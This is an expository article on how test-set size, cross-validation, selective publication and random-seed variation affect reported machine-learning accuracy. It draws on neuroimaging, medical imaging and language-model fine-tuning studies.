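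Some of their figures come from an even simpler case, in which the "model" is the average of the training numbers and the score is the squared distance from that average to each test number. With 24 observations and ten random splits, the variance of the averaged estimate was 17.3% higher when training on 75% of the observations than when training on half. It was 24.4% higher at 80% and 88.6% higher at 90%, where only two or three observations remain for each test.

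The answer of one half depends partly on a restriction. Afendras and Markatou only considered training sets that contain at least half the data. When they approximate the variance of a single test score as

*A*/*n*₁ + *B*/(*n* − *n*₁)

where *n*₁ is the number of training examples out of *n*, the lowest point lies below one half whenever *B* is larger than *A*, and the restriction moves the answer up to one half. For the average of normally distributed numbers, the variance with 24 observations is actually lowest with about 8 in the training set. The criterion favours testing so heavily because a badly trained model does not count against a split as long as its error can be estimated steadily. With some other ways of scoring errors, the best training share was about 80% for certain distributions.

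Dubbs (2021) chose yet another target, the noise in the data. In linear regression, even a perfect model makes errors if the outcomes contain random noise. Dubbs looked for the split whose test error is closest, on average, to the size of that noise, arguing that this shows how far a business should rely on a model. With *m* examples, *d* input variables and *p* training examples, the expected squared gap is approximately proportional to

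*d*(*d* + 2)/*p*² + 2/(*m* − *p*)

when *p* is much larger than *d*. The first term is the extra error of a model that has not learned perfectly, and the second is test-set noise. The first falls with the square of *p*, so after a while there is more to gain from testing than from training. Setting the derivative to zero for large *m* gives

*p* ≈ ( *d*(*d* + 2) )^(1/3) × *m*^(2/3)

The training set should grow with the full dataset, but more slowly. For ten input variables, Dubbs's full equation gives 64 training examples out of 100, 224 out of 500, about 2,000 out of 10,000 and about 48,000 out of a million.

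This pattern depends on how quickly linear regression learns. In the invented case with an error floor of 10%, the extra error falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the training-set size, so its square is inversely proportional to that size. Estimating the floor in that case would mean training on about three quarters of the data, whether there were 500 examples or 10,000. A practical objection to estimating the noise level is that the owner of a network usually wants to know how often that network will be wrong, which is a different number.

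For 500 examples, Kearns's tenth is 50 held-out examples, Afendras and Markatou's half is 250, and Dubbs's equation, with ten inputs, gives 276. The 290/210 split calculated earlier minimises a fourth quantity, the average squared error in estimating how well the fully trained network will perform. Afendras and Markatou report that Dobbin and Simon used a similar criterion in 2011 for classifiers based on gene data. All of these results assume a fixed collection, so they are not a reason for a researcher who trains on 500 examples to leave another 10,000 labelled ones unused.

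### Cross-validation and its overlapping folds

The usual remedy for a shortage of data is cross-validation. A researcher with 500 examples can divide them into ten equal parts, or folds, and train ten networks, each on 450 examples, with a different fold of 50 held out for testing. Each network learns from almost all the data, and every example is tested once, so the combined score is based on 500 predictions instead of the 100 from a single 400/100 split. If the predictions were independent, the standard error in the invented case would be about 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.6. The researcher then trains one more network on all 500 examples and uses that one.

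Ten-fold cross-validation takes ten training runs, plus one for the final model. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests each example separately, so a dataset of 500 examples would take 500 runs. For squared error with normally distributed data, Afendras and Markatou found that leave-one-out gives the lowest variance, but the advantage is usually small. With 50 observations, the variance was 0.9% higher with five folds than with leave-one-out. With 24 observations and two folds, it was 7.3% higher.

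However, the folds are not independent. With ten folds of 50, any two of the networks share 400 of their 450 training examples, and every example tested in one fold helps to train the other nine networks. An unusual group of examples can therefore affect all ten scores. The problem is worse when researchers repeatedly split the data at random, because the test sets overlap too. Two random test sets of 100 from the same 500 examples share an average of 20.

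If each of *J* scores has variance *V* and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

*V* × ( 1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J* )

If the scores are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is *V*/*J*, which shrinks towards zero as splits are added, but if they are correlated, the variance never falls below ρ*V*. More splits average out the effect of any particular split, but the 500 examples may themselves be unusual, and splitting them again cannot correct for that. At a correlation of 0.2, Afendras and Markatou calculate that 36 splits are enough for ρ*V* to make up 90% of the variance.

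Researchers often overlook this correlation when they compare two methods. They record the difference in accuracy for each split, calculate the standard deviation *s* of the differences, and use *s*/√*J* as the standard error of the average. This formula treats the differences as independent. It also uses a value of *s* that is too small, because correlated differences lie closer together, and on average *s*² is only *V*(1 − ρ).

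Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. They approximated the correlation by the share of the data used for testing. This would be exactly right for random splits if every training set produced the same network, because the scores would then be related only through the test examples they share. With that value of ρ, the variance of the average becomes

*s*² × ( 1/*J* + *n*_test/*n*_train )

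Suppose one method beats another by an average of 2 points over ten random 400/100 splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The uncorrected standard error is 2.5 × √0.1, or 0.8 points, which puts the average difference 2.5 standard errors from zero and makes it significant at the 5% level. The correction replaces 0.1 with 0.1 + 100/400 = 0.35, which raises the standard error to 2.5 × √0.35, or 1.5 points. The average difference is then only 1.35 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance.

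If the researcher made 100 splits of the same 500 examples and got the same average and standard deviation, the difference would be eight standard errors from zero under the uncorrected calculation and about 1.6 under the corrected one. The extra 90 splits use no new data, so they should not make the evidence much stronger.

The correction is approximate because, as Afendras and Markatou point out, the true correlation can be higher or lower than the test share. The two agree well in their simple case of an average, where the correlation was about 0.26 with a quarter of the data held out and about 0.1 with a tenth. Neural networks can vary a great deal with the training sample and the seed, so there is less reason to expect close agreement for them.

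A confidence interval for a single classifier is also difficult to obtain without a separate test set. Laber and Murphy attribute this to how classification errors are counted. A small change in a classifier can move an example across the boundary between two classes, changing its score from right to wrong. With a small training set, the resampled estimates may therefore be far from normally distributed. They found that common methods, such as assuming a normal distribution or repeatedly resampling the estimate, did not reliably give intervals with the stated confidence level.

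Their alternative bounds the gap between training error and true error by using resampling to estimate how large it can get among all classifiers that fit the data about as well as the chosen one. It did better in their experiments, but the efficient way to compute it works only for models that add up simple components with adjustable weights. Deep networks do not have that form, although their error rate also jumps when a prediction flips from right to wrong.

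### Is a large held-out set unrealistic?

Critics of small-data research are right to object to large validation sets, because nobody with 100 training labels has 10,000 more to hold out. The same objection is not valid for large test sets.

Test examples do not influence the trained network, as long as nobody uses the test score to make choices. If a researcher trains a network on 100 examples and tests it on 10,000, the network is the same one that a user with only those 100 examples would produce. The large test set only lets the researcher measure the network's performance more precisely.

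A large validation set helps the learner choose better settings. Suppose one learning rate gives 80% accuracy and another gives 82%, and the two resulting networks disagree on a tenth of the examples. A validation set of 50 identifies the better rate only about two times in three, while one of 10,000 identifies it almost every time. Someone who trains on 100 examples and chooses settings on 10,000 has used 10,100 labels, so the result does not show what the method can do with 100. Choosing every setting this way, from network size to stopping time, can add up to a large advantage.

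In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues criticised the use of validation sets much larger than the labelled training set. Semi-supervised methods learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In a common benchmark of photographed house numbers, researchers trained on 1,000 labels but chose their settings using about 7,000 others. Oliver and colleagues noted that in a real application, those 7,000 would have been used for training. They also showed that with a validation set a tenth the size of the labelled training set, researchers could not feasibly tell the competing methods apart.

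Perez, Kiela and Cho found a similar problem with language models in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). Earlier studies had reported that these models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, but the studies had often used many more labelled examples to choose its wording. When Perez and colleagues chose the prompt with just those few examples, by cross-validation or a related method, their choice was only slightly better than a random one and much worse than one based on a large held-out set.

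Researchers can answer the objection and keep precise tests by fixing the total number of labels each method may use for training and choosing settings. With a limit of 500, one method might use 450 for training and 50 for choosing settings. Another might use cross-validation to compare settings, then train on all 500 with the best ones. In the example of the two learning rates, cross-validation would compare the rates on 500 answers instead of 50 and identify the better one about nine times in ten, or somewhat less often because the folds are related. The 10,000 test examples don't count towards the limit, and researchers use them only after choosing the settings for both methods.

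## Why small studies report higher accuracy

Surveys of brain-imaging research find that studies with more participants tend to report lower accuracy when they train classifiers to tell the brain scans of patients from those of healthy people, even though more training data usually makes a classifier better. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) quotes correlations between sample size and accuracy that Neuhaus and Popescu found in 2018: −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Squaring these correlations shows that sample size accounts for only 10% to 18% of the variation in accuracy between studies, so many individual studies depart from the trend.

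The gap between small and large studies is wide for depression, where several small studies reported accuracies of 80% or more. In a 2018 competition, 49 teams trained classifiers on scans from 1,792 people. Their entries scored between 60% and 65% when the organisers tested them on scans from 448 others. *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder* reports 61% accuracy in two large collections of scans, using both deep networks and simpler classifiers, and compares this with an average of 84% across small studies.

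Most of this literature consists of small studies. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, gathered the sample sizes of 642 studies, most of them from published reviews, and found a median of 89. Reported accuracy was generally lower in studies with larger samples. The depression studies in one review did not follow this pattern, but none of them had a large sample.

### Errors of ten percentage points

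Varoquaux used a simulation to find out how far a small study's score can be from the truth. The simulated data came from two overlapping groups, and the classifier was a linear support-vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary. Varoquaux set the distance between the groups so that the classifier had an accuracy of 75%, cross-validated it on between 30 and 1,000 examples, and then measured its accuracy on 10,000 new ones. After 1,000 repetitions, 90% of the errors fell within about these margins:

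| Examples | Leave-one-out | 50 random splits | Counting right answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 points | ±15.3 points | ±13.0 points |
| 100 | ±10.3 | ±8.1 | ±7.1 |
| 300 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | ±2.3 |

The last column gives the binomial margin for a fixed classifier tested on independent examples. Most of the error is test-set noise. The errors were about the same size when Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule, which did not depend on the training sample.

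Researchers can easily miss errors this large. They often estimate the margin of error for a cross-validated score from how much the accuracy varies between splits, but the splits share examples, so the estimate can be too small. With 100 examples and 50 random splits, this method gave a margin of 2.0 points when the errors actually ranged over 8.1 points.

Real scans gave similar results. In earlier experiments, Varoquaux and others set aside about half of each dataset and compared the score on that half with the cross-validated score from the other. The two often differed by 10 points or more in either direction. A public competition on diagnosing schizophrenia used data from 144 people, 86 for training and the rest split into test sets of 30 and 28. An entry's scores on the two test sets typically differed by up to 15 points. Varoquaux halves this difference to estimate the error of a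 single score, but if the two errors are independent and equally large, it should be divided by the square root of two, which gives about 11 points. Either margin is too wide to rank entries with similar accuracies.

### Separating the training set from the test set

Most small studies have both a small training set and a small test set, so a survey of studies cannot show which one accounts for the higher accuracy. Flint and colleagues separated the two effects using scans of 1,868 people from the 2018 depression competition, half of them patients and half healthy. They described each scan with 58,255 measurements of grey matter. A linear support-vector machine trained on 1,254 of these people correctly classified 61% of a separate group.

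The researchers then imitated small studies by drawing random samples of 4 to 150 people, with 1,000 samples of each size. In the first design, they used each sample for both training and testing, with leave-one-out cross-validation. In the second, they varied only the training set and tested every classifier on 300 people. In the third, they trained one classifier on the 1,254 people and varied only the test set. They repeated the experiments with a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans.

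| What varied | 20 people: average (range) | Standard deviation | 100 people: average (range) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole study | 56% (10% to 95%) | 15 points | 60% (35% to 81%) | 6 points |
| Training set only | 59% (32% to 69%) | 7 | 64% (51% to 70%) | 3 |
| Test set only | 67% (35% to 95%) | 11 | 66% (51% to 79%) | 4 |
| Test set only, guessing | 50% (15% to 85%) | 11 | 50% (39% to 63%) | 4 |

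Scores of 95% appeared only when the test set was small. On a test set of 300 people, no classifier in the table scored above 70%, including those trained on just 20 people. The dummy classifier scored up to 85% on 20 people without using the scans, so the high scores do not depend on anything particular to brains or depression. Flint and colleagues also repeated the third design with 48 other pipelines, which combined random forests or one of two kinds of support-vector machine with various ways of reducing the number of measurements. All but one showed the same pattern, and the exception gave everybody the same diagnosis.

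Flint and colleagues conclude that large test sets, rather than large datasets as such, protect against misleading scores. A study that tests on 20 of its 1,000 participants is as exposed to test-set noise as one that tests on 20 of its 40. In Flint and colleagues' first design, a larger dataset did make the scores more reliable, but leave-one-out cross-validation tests every participant, so the number of test cases grew with the dataset.

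Small training sets, by contrast, produced some poor classifiers. Some trained on 20 people scored as low as 32% when tested on 300, which is far too low to be explained by chance in testing. They had learned patterns that gave the wrong answer more often than the right one, and the large test set measured their accuracy correctly. Flint and colleagues saw no improvement beyond 30 training examples, although their supplementary figures show average accuracy rising from 61% at 30 to 64% at 100.

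### Checking the reported probabilities

In the design that varied only the test set, Flint and colleagues report a 30% chance of measuring an accuracy of 70% or higher with 20 test cases, and a 13% chance with 100. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 61%, the binomial distribution gives about 28% with 20 cases, close to the reported value, but only about 4% with 100.

According to the supplement, the test samples all came from one pool of 300 people. The average score was about 66% at every sample size, so the classifier's accuracy in this pool must have been about 66%. The 61% figure came from a separate group of about 300 people. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two groups of this size is about 4 points, so chance can easily account for the 5-point gap.

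The reported probabilities also seem to leave out scores of exactly 70%. For the dummy classifier with 10 test cases, the supplement gives a 39% chance of scoring "50% or higher". That is close to the 38% chance of getting more than five heads in ten throws of a fair coin, whereas the chance of getting at least five is 62%. If accuracy in the pool of 300 people was 66%, the chance of scoring above 70% is about 27% with 20 people drawn from the pool and 12% with 100. These figures are close to the reported 30% and 13%, so the agreement between 28% and 30% was a coincidence.

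These details don't change the main result, but they do affect the study's advice about test-set size. If the true accuracy is 61%, the chance of scoring 70% on a test of 100 new people is lower than the reported 13%. But even with 300 test cases, the researchers' two estimates of the same classifier's accuracy were five points apart.

### How chance errors become one-sided

Test-set noise lowers scores as often as it raises them. In the first design, the average accuracy was 56% with 20 people and 60% with 100. If researchers published every study, small studies would report slightly lower accuracies on average, as theory predicts, and their results would vary more. The surveys show the opposite trend, so some process must remove low scores or favour high ones.

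Selective publication can make small studies report higher accuracy. Suppose that many teams test classifiers with a true accuracy of 61%, and that small studies are published only if they score at least 70%. With 20 test cases, 28% of studies reach 70%, and their average score is 74%. With 100 test cases, 4% reach it, and their average is 71%. With 1,000, almost none would reach it, but journals may accept a study of that size whatever its result, and its score will be close to 61%. Published accuracy would then fall from 74% to 61% as test sets grew, although all the classifiers were equally good.

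A single team can produce the same effect by trying many pipelines and reporting the best one. If 50 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 61% and their errors are independent, the best score is expected to be about 84% on 20 test cases, 72% on 100 and just over 64% on 1,000. Real pipelines make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

Varoquaux demonstrated this with recordings of one person's brain activity while looking at faces and places. After swapping the two labels in every other session, so that no pipeline should do better than 50%, Varoquaux tried almost 50 standard pipelines. With all 12 sessions, their scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions, the best reached 57%, and with four, 71%. All the pipelines were reasonable choices, so a researcher who tried only a few and reported the best could have believed that the result was real.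 Varoquaux admits that some promising methods from his own research group later failed on other datasets, and recommends comparing methods on several datasets.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, combined these effects in a formula. They assume that the average accuracy a team obtains from *n* examples, before anyone decides whether to publish, is

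*A* + α*n*^β + ζ/√*n*

The first two terms are the learning curve, written as accuracy instead of error. It rises towards a limit *A* because α and β are both negative. The last term is the inflation from reusing the same test data during development, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. In one of their simulated examples, *A* is 0.75, α is −0.75, β is −0.57 and ζ is 0.85. The true accuracy rises from 61% at 20 examples to 70% at 100 and 74% at 1,000, while the average accuracy teams obtain falls from 80% to 78% and then 76%. Publishing only the higher scores makes the fall steeper.

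Saidi and colleagues also worked backwards from published scores to the learning curve. This succeeded in simulations where they knew the right answer. In one, 20 teams chose their measurements using all the data, including the later test examples, and reported only scores above a threshold. Applied to published studies of brain disorders, the method gave an estimated limit for each disorder, which the researchers compared with a large study that had appeared later:

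| Disorder | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in the large study | People or scans in the large study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84% to 96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70% to 81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80% to 93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The large studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia fall within the intervals, but the autism study falls well below. Saidi and colleagues suggest that a better model might close the gap. Alternatively, their method may not have removed enough of the inflation. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true limits and that large studies for comparison are often unavailable.

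### Whether larger samples are harder to classify

Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, argue that larger samples contain more varied patients, which may lower accuracy independently of selection. A small study can recruit people of similar age and with similar symptoms from one city, while a large study has to relax its criteria and recruit more widely. Among the schizophrenia studies they collected, the best small ones reached 90% accuracy or more. The highest accuracy fell steadily above 50 people per group and was below 70% in studies with more than 150.

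Schnack and Kahn describe a classifier by its effect size *d*, the distance between the average outputs for patients and healthy people divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the outputs are normally distributed, accuracy is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a classifier reaches 90% accuracy in a uniform group of patients, and a second group shares a fraction *f* of the brain differences that distinguish the first from healthy people. Training on both groups multiplies *d* by √((1 + *f*)/2). Training on one group and testing on the other multiplies it by *f*.

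If the groups share half of their differences, accuracy falls from 90% to 87% when the classifier is trained on both groups, and to 74% when it is trained on one and tested on the other. Even if they shared none of them, training on both would give 82%. A mixture of two groups is therefore not enough to explain a fall from 90% to below 70%, which would require more groups, more variation within each, or an additional cause. Schnack and Kahn also name publication bias as a likely cause.

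*Individual differences v. the average patient* gives the same explanation for ADHD studies. It argues that larger samples include more of the disorder's biological variety and more differences between scanners, which makes it harder to find one rule that fits everyone. It adds that small studies may control their conditions better or happen to select a more uniform group.

Flint and colleagues point out that patient variety cannot explain their results, because they drew their small samples at random from the same 1,868 people and the dummy classifier's predictions did not depend on the patients. Misleading scores can therefore arise without differences in variety. Such differences may still contribute in published research, where small studies do not recruit at random from the population that large studies sample.

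Under both explanations, a small study's classifier should be less accurate on a large, varied group. On new patients who meet the original study's strict criteria, accuracy should hold up if the small sample was easier to classify, but fall if the original score was high by chance and selected for being high. Varoquaux notes that few studies have applied the same pipeline to both small, uniform groups and large, varied ones. One exception is a 2017 autism study by Abraham and colleagues, in which pooling data from several sites improved predictions, even though autism is a very varied disorder.

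Differences between sites can also raise accuracy. The 1,868 people in the depression experiment came from three scanners with different proportions of patients. According to the counts in the Flint and colleagues supplement, guessing the more common diagnosis at each person's scanner would be right for 1,161 people, or 62%, about the same as the classifier's 61%. The researchers found that the mix of scanners in a training sample explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, but this does not show whether the classifier had learned to recognise scanners.

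*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* used data from 5,365 people. Its classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and for healthy people) of about 62%. This fell to about 52%, little better than guessing, when the researchers adjusted the data to remove differences between sites. The drop suggests that the classifiers relied partly on those differences, although the adjustment may also have removed some real signs of depression. A large test set from the same scanners would not have revealed such reliance.

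Selection and patient variety probably both contribute to the higher accuracy of small studies, but nobody has measured how much each one does. The meta-analysis *Magnetic resonance imaging–based machine learning classification of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* found visual signs of publication bias, but a measure of sample size explained only 6.6% of the variation between studies, so other factors account for most of the differences in this field.

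### What carries over to deep networks

The main experiments of Varoquaux and of Flint and colleagues used linear classifiers. Their results on test-set noise apply equally to deep networks, because the noise depends only on the accuracy and the number of independent test cases. Varoquaux's perfect classifier and the dummy classifier of Flint and colleagues support this, since neither learned anything from the training scans. The effect of trying many pipelines also applies to deep networks, which have at least as many settings to try.

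The finding that 30 training examples were nearly enough for a linear classifier does not apply to more complex models. Flint and colleagues attribute it to the simplicity of the rule that a linear classifier learns, and expect more complex models to improve with more data. But even with around 1,000 training examples, the deep networks in the 2018 competition did no better than simpler methods on this problem.

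*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviews 264 studies, many of them using deep networks, that drew on scans, voice recordings, handwriting and other data. The median reported accuracy was 95.3%. Across the 209 studies compared, accuracy fell weakly as sample size increased (rank correlation −0.22). For electrical recordings of the brain, where convolutional networks were the most common type of model, the correlation was −0.39.

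In brain imaging, where nearly all the models were deep networks, the correlation between sample size and reported accuracy was +0.18. With fewer than 50 studies, a value this small could easily be due to chance. Even a flat or rising trend would not show that the reported accuracies are right. Many of these studies trained on single slices of a scan without keeping each person's slices together, so the same person could appear in both the training set and the test set, however many participants there were. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite an analysis in which this form of leakage raised accuracy by about 26 points.

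The correlation was also stronger among studies that relied mainly on cross-validation (−0.38) than among those that used a single held-out test set (−0.01). This might be because held-out test sets discourage repeated tuning, but the studies may have differed in other ways, and the review selected the most cited papers on each kind of data instead of a random sample. Only 20 of the 264 studies tested their models on data from another source. In eight of ten within-study comparisons, accuracy on outside data was lower than the original accuracy.

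### Audits of claimed improvements

Small test sets also affect claims that a new network is better than existing ones. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined 221 papers on segmentation, in which a network marks the outline of an organ or tumour. The papers came from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a leading venue for medical imaging research. More than half did not assess how much their results might vary, and only one gave confidence intervals.

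A second audit, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), added 126 classification papers from the same conference. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. Among papers with a separate test set, the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. The median lead of the best method over the second best was 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy for classification.

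For each paper with enough information, the researchers estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was in fact at least as good as the first. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough information | 43 | 131 |
| Probability above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

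Segmentation did better despite its smaller test sets because each image provides more information. A classification is either right or wrong, but the usual segmentation score, the Dice coefficient, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the network's outline overlaps with an expert's.

The estimates depend on how often two methods are both right about the same image, which papers almost never report. The audit instead used a typical value of 67%, taken from five image networks on 12 other medical tasks. This is too low for two very accurate networks, since networks that score 90% and 89%, for example, must both be right on at least 79% of images. In such cases the audit used the lowest possible value, which assumes that the two networks never fail on the same image and makes their ranking look less certain than it probably is.

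This objection doesn't change the main conclusion. If two networks disagree on only 10% of 500 images and one leads by a percentage point, the probability that the other is at least as good is still about 24%. Reducing that probability to 5% would take about 2,700 images, or about 4,000 if the networks disagree on 15%. The audit's own estimate for classification was at least eight times the median test set, or 4,000 images, and for segmentation ten times, or about 620. Christodoulou and colleagues also repeated their analysis with higher and lower levels of agreement and reached the same conclusion.

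A high probability means that the published test could not settle the claim, which may still be true. The audit is lenient in one respect, because it accounts for chance in the test set but not for differences between training runs.

The size of an adequate test set also depends on the score that researchers report. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 models on each of 12 segmentation tasks and another 19 on each of 12 classification tasks. The researchers fitted a distribution to each model's real results, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and checked how often common confidence intervals contained the true value. Some combinations of task, score and method gave reliable intervals with a few dozen cases, while others needed several thousand. André and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires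 companies to report confidence intervals when they seek approval for medical devices that use AI.

Scores that weight every class equally needed more cases than scores that weight every image equally. If a rare disease makes up 4% of a 500-image test set, accuracy for that disease is measured on 20 images, so its margin of error is as wide as in a study that tested only 20 people.

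## How much repeated training runs differ

Networks trained by the same method on the same examples usually get different test scores if their random seeds differ. The higher-scoring network may also do better on new examples, or the difference may be an accident of the test set. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model (continued its training on new material) to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 out of 100 on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap was larger than the effect of any change they made to the data or the training recipe. By contrast, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found image networks whose scores on 10,000 images differed by more than a percentage point even though their true accuracies were almost the same.

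### Training variation and test-set noise

Suppose a method is tested on 100 images. Every training run gets 70 of them right and 10 wrong, and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 20. If new images from the same source come in the same proportions, every run has a true accuracy of 80%, because chance differences average out over unlimited images. On these 100 images, however, the scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and about one run in eight scores 83% or more.

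Let *e* be the true error of a run, ê its test error on *n* examples, and *r* the fraction of runs that mislabel a particular example. Jordan proved that, on average over possible test sets,

variance of ê between runs = (1 − 1/*n*) × variance of *e* + (1/*n*) × average of *r*(1 − *r*)

The first term is training variation and the second is test-set noise. An example adds nothing to the noise if all runs get it right or all get it wrong, and adds the most if half get it right. For the 100 images, the average of *r*(1 − *r*) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives the 2.2 points. If the true error also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the scores would be 3.0 points.

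The variance of test scores between runs is therefore, on average, at least as large as the variance of the true error, so someone who trains ten networks and reports the standard deviation of their scores will tend to overstate how much the networks differ in true error.

### Jordan's repeated runs

Jordan trained a small image network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the usual 10,000. There were four training durations, from no training at all to 64 epochs (passes through the training set), with 60,000 runs of each. To estimate the variance of the true error, Jordan rearranged the equation:

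estimated variance of *e* = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [ variance of ê − (1/*n*²) × sum of *r*(1 − *r*) over the test set ]

Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each. The BERT models learned to tell whether two sentences have the same meaning from 3,668 sentence pairs, and Jordan tested them on 1,725 other pairs. In the table below, the last column is the square of the third column divided by the square of the second.

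| Training | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT, smaller model | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT, larger model | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

After 4 epochs of training, repeated runs on CIFAR-10 produced networks that differed in true accuracy. After 64 epochs, the variance of the test scores was about twenty times the variance of the true accuracy, so nearly all of the spread in scores was test-set noise.

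Whether a fully trained network labelled one test image correctly was almost independent of whether it labelled another correctly. For example, 36.2% of runs labelled one image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Training is also very sensitive to small changes. When Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 epochs, the resulting network disagreed with the one trained from the original weights on 5.14% of test images. Networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

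### Lucky seeds

The average accuracy after 64 epochs was 94.42%, but some seeds scored above 95%. To find out whether these seeds were really better, Jordan divided the test images into two halves of 5,000. The top quarter of runs on the first half should have beaten the average on that half by about 0.26 points. On the second half, they beat it by 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

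*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) compared up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10. Jordan's results show that choosing the best-scoring seed would gain almost nothing. Only 5% of the variance in test scores reflected real differences between the trained networks, so a seed that scores 0.6 points above average on the test set should be about 0.03 points better on new images.

Choosing the best of several runs helps when some runs really are better than others. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reported substantial gains from fine-tuning BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks and keeping the best run. Jordan's figures support this for the larger BERT model, but for the smaller one, the 15% of seeds that scored highest on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

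The random seed can also matter more on data from a different source. Jordan's ImageNet networks had almost the same true accuracy on ordinary photographs, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points, but on a collection of sketches the estimate was 0.257 points.

### Seeds and small training sets

Jordan's image networks had large training sets, and every run used the same images and differed only in the seed. The finding that fully trained networks are nearly equal may therefore not hold for networks trained on a few hundred examples.

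Changing only the random seed can greatly change the results of fine-tuning on a small dataset, partly because some runs fail. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, used 25 seeds on each of several language tasks. In failed runs, the larger BERT model did no better than always giving the most common answer. Small training sets, which many researchers had blamed, caused failures mainly because three passes through them gave the model too few training steps. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by cutting three tasks to 1,000 training examples each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one run failed across all three tasks, and the spread between runs returned to almost its original size.

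Their improved recipe trained for 20 epochs with a gentler start. With it, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points on RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has 2,491 training examples. On the sentence-matching task that Jordan also used, the standard deviation of a related score fell from 3.9 to 0.8 points. Jordan trained for only three epochs, so a better recipe might have removed much of the larger model's variation.

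Mosbach and colleagues attributed the remaining spread to differences in how well the networks generalise, but they measured RTE scores on only 278 examples. Jordan showed that, for tasks with two possible answers, the variance in test scores between runs with equal true error is the average error divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test examples. This formula assumes that if, say, 30% of runs give a certain answer to each example in a group, that answer is right for about 30% of the group. It predicted the spread well on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. With an error of 32.7% and 278 examples, it gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the assumption holds for RTE, test-set noise accounts for most of the observed 2.7 points, and the standard deviation in true accuracy is only about 1.2 points.

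Training-set size is a poor guide to how much scores vary between seeds. The scores of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek model varied by several points even though it had 59,107 training examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned another language model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.07 to 18 points across tasks, and its correlation with training-set size was only −0.25. Runs with similar scores could still give different answers. On one task, the standard deviation was 2.8 points, but pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 21% of the test examples.

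### The choice of training examples

The effect of the training sample is easiest to measure with a very large test set. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) trained three kinds of image network on 24 to 640 medical images and tested them on 244,912. The standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 points. A test set of that size adds at most 0.1 points of noise, so nearly all of this variation came from the choice of training images and the random seed. Despite the variation, repeated runs showed that one network was significantly better than another at 24 and 80 training images, and significantly worse at 240 and 400.

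Other studies found the same sensitivity in different settings:

- With 32 training examples, both the seed and the choice of examples caused large differences between fine-tuned language models in *MEAL* (2022).
- *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Crosslingual Transfer* (2020) adapted language models to up to 40 languages from a few examples, and the results depended heavily on which examples it used.
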